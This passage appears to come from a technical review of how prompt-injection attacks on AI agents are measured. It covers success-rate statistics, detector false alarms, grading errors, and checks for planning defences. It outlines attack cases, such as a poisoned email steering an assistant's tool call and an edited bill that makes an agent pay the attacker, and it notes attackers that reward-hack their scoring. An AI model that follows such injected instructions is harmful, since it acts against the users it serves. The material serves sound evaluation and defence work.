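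The British institute had also sponsored Gray Swan's competition and helped design the scenarios, and the American institute had commented on the scoring. Gray Swan gave both institutes the full set of attacks, but gave each company only the attacks on its own models and on open models. The institutes can therefore test a company's model with attacks that the company may not have trained on.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

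### One model, several success rates

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three published attack success rates for a single attempt. The rate was 0.5% in Gray Swan's competition and 2.5% in the replay of successful attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The tests used the same model but different attacks. The competition's figure includes all entrants' failed attempts, while the other two come from attacks that testers had selected for their strength.

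The denominator of a success rate can affect the result as much as the choice of attacks. Entrants in the competition could try an attack first and submit it for judging only if it seemed to work. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the 13 models. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. Neither figure is comparable with the per-submission rates from the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, where people submitted every trigger they wanted to try and did not have to hide the attack.

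The published rates for Gemini 2.5 are just as hard to compare. Gray Swan's 8.5% is the share of human attempts that succeeded against the Pro model. The 100% from the evolutionary search is the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the search eventually succeeded against the same model. The 94.6% in Google's calendar test is the share of conversations in which the best of several triggers worked on Flash, a smaller model.

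Ranking the companies is equally hard. OpenAI's figure of below 4% for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts by GPT-Red, which could practise on the model first. Anthropic's figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 comes from a test that allowed 15 attempts but used prewritten attacks. GPT-5.6 might do better than Opus 5 on Anthropic's benchmark or against GPT-Red. A fair comparison would need the same attacker, number of attempts and safeguards for both models.

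## How to read a reported attack success rate

Even when one attacker faces one system, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on which event the tester counts as a success. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, which Microsoft researchers helped to organise, that recorded several such events for every attempt. In the competition, 839 people sent 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant, mostly trying to make it send a confirmation to a particular address. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence did not flag it, and the assistant called its email tool with the right arguments. Competitors knew which defences they faced and learned which of these steps each email had passed.

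*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) lists the share of emails that passed each step in the competition's two phases.

| Event | First phase (370,724 emails) | Second phase (90,916 emails) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| The email got past the defence | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| The assistant called the email tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
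| The whole attack succeeded | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The ASR for the first phase is therefore 51% if success means evading the defence, and less than 1% if it means achieving the attacker's goal.

A developer has to test the detector and the model together, because the success rate of a complete attack can be much lower than the share of triggers that evade the detector multiplied by the share that steer the model when there is no detector. Over both phases, about 50% of the emails got past the defence and about 10% caused a tool call. Multiplying these figures gives about 5%, but only 1.7% of the emails did both, going by Hashmi and colleagues' breakdown. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the emails the defences detected had caused tool calls much more often than the ones they missed. This is probably because blunt commands tend to both steer the model and set off the detector, while vague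 requests tend to do neither.

An ASR also depends on which cases are left out. When Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, it sometimes mistook the secret that the attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it from the text. The attacker could not have succeeded in those scenarios, so Nasr and colleagues excluded them from that detector's ASR. Counting them as failed attacks would have lowered it.

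### Success after k attempts

An ASR per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. An ASR per scenario counts each scenario once, as a success if any of the permitted attempts works. If every attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A stranger who can send 100 calendar invitations for free will therefore probably succeed, even though the assistant resists 99% of them.

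The formula holds for a single scenario but gives the wrong result when applied to an average ASR over scenarios of unequal difficulty. Each row of the table describes 100 scenarios whose ASR averages 1% per attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Broken after 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in all 100 scenarios | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% in 50 scenarios, 0% in the other 50 | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
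| 10% in 10 scenarios, 0% in the other 90 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the attacker soon breaks the ten vulnerable scenarios, and further attempts break no others. If attempts are independent, the formula overestimates success over more than one attempt whenever scenarios differ in difficulty.

Published results show the same effect. The Decoder reported an ASR of 4.7% for one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5. The formula predicts that this would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the reported figures were 33.6% and 63%. Yin and colleagues' curriculum-trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra 18.3% of the time with one attempt and 45% with ten, where the formula predicts 87%. Both tests probably included some scenarios that the attacker broke easily and others that it could hardly break.

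Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who reads the target's answers can improve with each attempt. In Jain and colleagues' control experiment, only the attacker with access to its history succeeded. Both effects can be large, and nobody knows their sizes beforehand, so testers should run the attack for the full k attempts and publish the ASR at several attempt counts up to k.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues point out that automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, but may take less time or succeed in more scenarios.

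### What a small sample can show

Suppose a defence survives an attack in all 80 scenarios of a test. The true ASR could still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, one looks for the rate p at which a run of 80 failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%.

If no attack succeeds in n scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is approximately 3/n. The bound is about 7% for 40 scenarios, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. For 80 scenarios with no successful attacks, the bound is 3.7%, and the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 4.5%. An attacker with a true success rate of 3.7% in one scenario would have a 53% chance of succeeding within 20 independent attempts, so a defence that blocks every attack in 80 scenarios could still have a serious weakness.

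Comparing two defences takes more data than measuring one. An ASR near 50% on 80 scenarios has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. If two defences are each tested on a different set of 80 scenarios, their ASRs need to differ by about 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Testing both on the same scenarios can reduce the difference needed, if the tester publishes the result for each scenario.

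These calculations treat the scenarios as independent, which they seldom are. Ma and colleagues tested AutoDojo on 389 AgentDojo cases, but made these by combining only 57 user tasks with 21 attacker goals. One unusual user task can affect as many as nine cases. The sample is especially small for action-open requests, in which the user lets outside text determine the action. Their ASR of 54.2% against PIGuard on these requests means 13 of 24 cases, all from four user tasks. Even if the 24 cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 72%.

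Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They argue that a single success is enough to show what a realistic attacker can do, and say they draw conclusions only from large differences. This is reasonable for showing that a defence can fail, but anyone claiming that a defence works or beats another needs the intervals.

Such an interval also doesn't account for randomness in the attack itself, so a tester should repeat the whole attack from several starting points and report how much the results vary.

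### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flagged inputs are harmless.

Suppose a detector scans 100,000 calendar entries, 100 of which contain an injection. It catches 90% of injections and has a false positive rate of 1%.

- It raises 90 correct alarms, from the 100 injections.
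- It raises 999 false alarms, from the 99,900 harmless entries.

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. Catching every injection would raise this share only to 9%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the ceiling Abdelnabi and colleagues set when calibrating their detectors, the same calendar would produce 4,995 false alarms.

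This problem is hard to see in many test sets because they contain far more attacks than a real inbox does. If half the samples were injections, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A buyer should therefore ask for the false positive rate and combine it with her own estimate of how often attacks occur.

### Harmless text that looks suspicious

The false positive rate depends on which harmless text the tester chooses. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to test whether detectors overreact to particular words, such as "ignore". They picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in known attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with injection. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people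 checked them. In a typical example, a programmer asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code.

The table shows the share of each kind of text that five detectors labelled correctly.

| Detector | NotInject | Other harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.88% | 26.82% | 97.10% |
| Protect AI v2 | 56.64% | 86.20% | 48.60% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.61% | 90.89% | 53.19% |
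| Llama Guard 3 | 99.71% | 95.18% | 28.28% |
| InjecGuard | 87.32% | 85.74% | 77.39% |

The first Prompt Guard correctly passed only three of the 339 harmless texts in NotInject, and it flagged nearly three-quarters of the other harmless text. Llama Guard 3 passed almost everything in NotInject but missed most of the attacks.

Every text in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. This makes it misleading to describe a score of 50% as random guessing, as Li and Liu do. The NotInject score is only meaningful alongside the share of attacks the detector catches.

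InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, which they published the following year as PIGuard. To reduce its reliance on trigger words, they first trained an ordinary detector. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of those tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector with these texts included. After retraining, the detector's NotInject score rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

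InjecGuard was not trained on NotInject itself, but the same language model wrote both NotInject and the similar texts in InjecGuard's training data, so the test may overstate InjecGuard's performance. Training directly on such texts has an even larger effect. In a test by Hashmi and colleagues, a simple detector flagged 65.2% of the NotInject texts, but only 0.6% after they added NotInject examples to its training data. A good NotInject score may mean only that the detector has learned to handle this style of text.

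More trigger words can also produce more false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* tested newer, general-purpose safety models and found that one of them, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

Raising a detector's alarm threshold does not necessarily prevent false alarms. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless but suspicious-looking texts and ran a fine-tuned detector on them. It gave 62.8% of the texts an injection score of at most 0.1 and 32.1% a score of at least 0.9, so even a threshold of 0.9 would still block almost a third of them.

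### What false alarms cost an agent

An agent usually reads several tool outputs during a task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. If a detector flags each harmless output with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in m harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With f = 30% and three outputs, this chance is 66%.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports almost exactly this situation on harmless AgentDojo outputs, where detectors flagged outputs that contained no instructions. Protect AI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks (95% interval 60% to 78%). PIGuard flagged 29.5% and would have stopped 59.8%, even though Li and Liu designed it to avoid false alarms.

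A test on ordinary text would not have revealed the high false positive rate. Protect AI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the tool outputs in τ-bench, another agent benchmark. Such high rates are avoidable, since the two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged 0.6% or less of the AgentDojo outputs.

These false alarms probably explain much of the lost utility in Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. The table shows the share of user tasks that each agent completed without an attack.

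| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.23% | 72.16% | 56.70% | 73.20% |
| Spotlighting | 75.26% | 76.29% | 39.18% | 68.04% |
| Sandwiching | 73.20% | 75.26% | 53.61% | 79.38% |
| Protect AI | 39.18% | 42.27% | 28.87% | 34.02% |
| PIGuard | 39.18% | 53.61% | 30.93% | 38.14% |
| Prompt Guard | 72.16% | 77.32% | 57.73% | 68.04% |
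| Model Armor | 58.76% | 60.82% | 50.52% | 57.73% |
| MELON | 57.73% | 65.98% | 57.73% | 59.79% |

Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 72 tasks without a defence and 38 with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. Small differences mean little. GPT-5 Mini appears to complete five more tasks with Prompt Guard than without it, but a detector is very unlikely to make an agent better at these tasks, so the difference is almost certainly due to chance.

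Detectors should be judged on utility as well as attack success rate. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded in about as many scenarios with Protect AI's detector as with Prompt Guard, but Protect AI's detector reduced the number of user tasks completed by 34, while Prompt Guard reduced it by two. Prompt Guard is an exception to Nasr and colleagues' claim that all the detectors substantially harm utility, which is true of the other three.

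The loss of utility also depends on what the system does after an alarm. Ma and colleagues deleted only the sentences that a detector flagged and let the agent read the rest. With PIGuard as the detector, the utility of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much newer model, still fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### Grading errors

A program or a language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes affect the reported ASR. When real successes are rare, false ones can outnumber them. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and ten succeed. A judge that recognises all ten but wrongly accepts 3% of the failures will report about 40 successes, or an ASR of 4% when the true figure is 1%. Few attacks on GPT-5 worked, which helps explain why only 29% of the successes that Hofer and colleagues' judge reported against that model were real.

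Adaptive attacks make scoring errors more likely. Nasr and colleagues warn that adversarial text can fool a classifier used as a judge, just as it can fool any other model. An attacker that keeps whichever trigger scores best will select triggers that fool the judge as well as triggers that really work.

The scoring rule can be at fault even without a judge. In one version of Nasr and colleagues' attack on StruQ, the probability of a target word determined the score, and the trained attacker could write both that word and the text around it. It soon learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, but this revealed nothing about StruQ. Researchers call it reward hacking when an attacker maximises its score without achieving the intended goal. Nasr and colleagues recommend using a score that closely matches the real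 goal and reading the triggers as well as the numbers, and they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

Code that inspects the agent's final actions is harder to fool, but it sometimes misclassified submissions in Nasr and colleagues' human competition. Human judges then ruled on the submissions that competitors appealed. Competitors had little reason to appeal a success, so appeals would mostly fix cases where the code had wrongly rejected an attack. To find errors in both directions, testers should check a random sample of failures as well as the successes.

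### Tests for agents that plan first

Designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan in advance, are easy to test unfairly. If the plan has no step for the attacker's action, any attacker would get an ASR of 0%, so the result confirms only that the software follows its plan. This is why Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests.

A harder test needs outside text that legitimately affects what the agent does next. Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they let outside text determine the agent's actions. Their AgentDojo counts exclude the workspace setting.

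| Type of request | What the outside text decides | AgentDojo cases | AgentDyn cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Neither the action nor its details | 127 | 165 |
| Parameter-open | Details, such as whom to pay and how much | 238 | 281 |
| Action-open | The action itself | 24 | 114 |

In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL's ASR was at most 1.8% on each of five models. But action-open requests made up only 6% of the cases, so even complete failure on them would have raised the average by only about six points. CaMeL also reduced utility, with agents completing 26% to 53% of their tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without any defence. On AgentDyn, according to results that Ma and colleagues cite, CaMeL's ASR and utility were both zero on every model.

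Parameter-open requests test a different weakness, because the attacker can reach the goal through a step already in the plan. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the attacker has edited to name his own account. PIGuard did not flag the altered bill, and the agent, which had no fixed plan, paid the attacker. A fixed plan would not have prevented this, because it would also have included the payment. Here CaMeL has to rely on its check of where the account number came from.

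That check has a drawback, because genuine bills contain account numbers too. A rule that rejects every account number from an outside document stops the attack but makes the assistant useless for paying bills. Each attack scenario of this kind therefore needs a harmless counterpart, such as the same request with a genuine bill, and the tester should report how often the assistant completes it.

### A checklist for a credible test

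Anyone reading a reported ASR can check whether the testers have provided the following:

1. Access: what the attacker received from each part of the system, including any confidence scores from a detector.
2. Knowledge of the defence: whether the attacker had its design, prompts or code, and ideally the ASR both with and without that information.
3. Budget: the number of attempts per scenario, the number of restarts, any training, and the model that wrote the triggers, with the ASR at several values of k.
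4. Attack families: results from static triggers and from more than one kind of adaptive attack, including gradient attacks if the weights are available and attempts by people who know the defence.
5. Unaltered baseline: how often the original triggers work before the attacker changes them, so that readers can see what the changes added.
6. Undefended control: the ASR of the same attacks on the same model with the defence off. Ma and colleagues' static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, so almost any defence would have looked excellent on that model.
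7. Utility: the share of ordinary tasks completed with the defence on and off, and the false positive rate on the kinds of text that the agent will actually read.
8. Uncertainty: the number of distinct tasks behind the percentage, a confidence interval, the variation between repeated attacks, and the error rate of the grader on cases that a person has checked.
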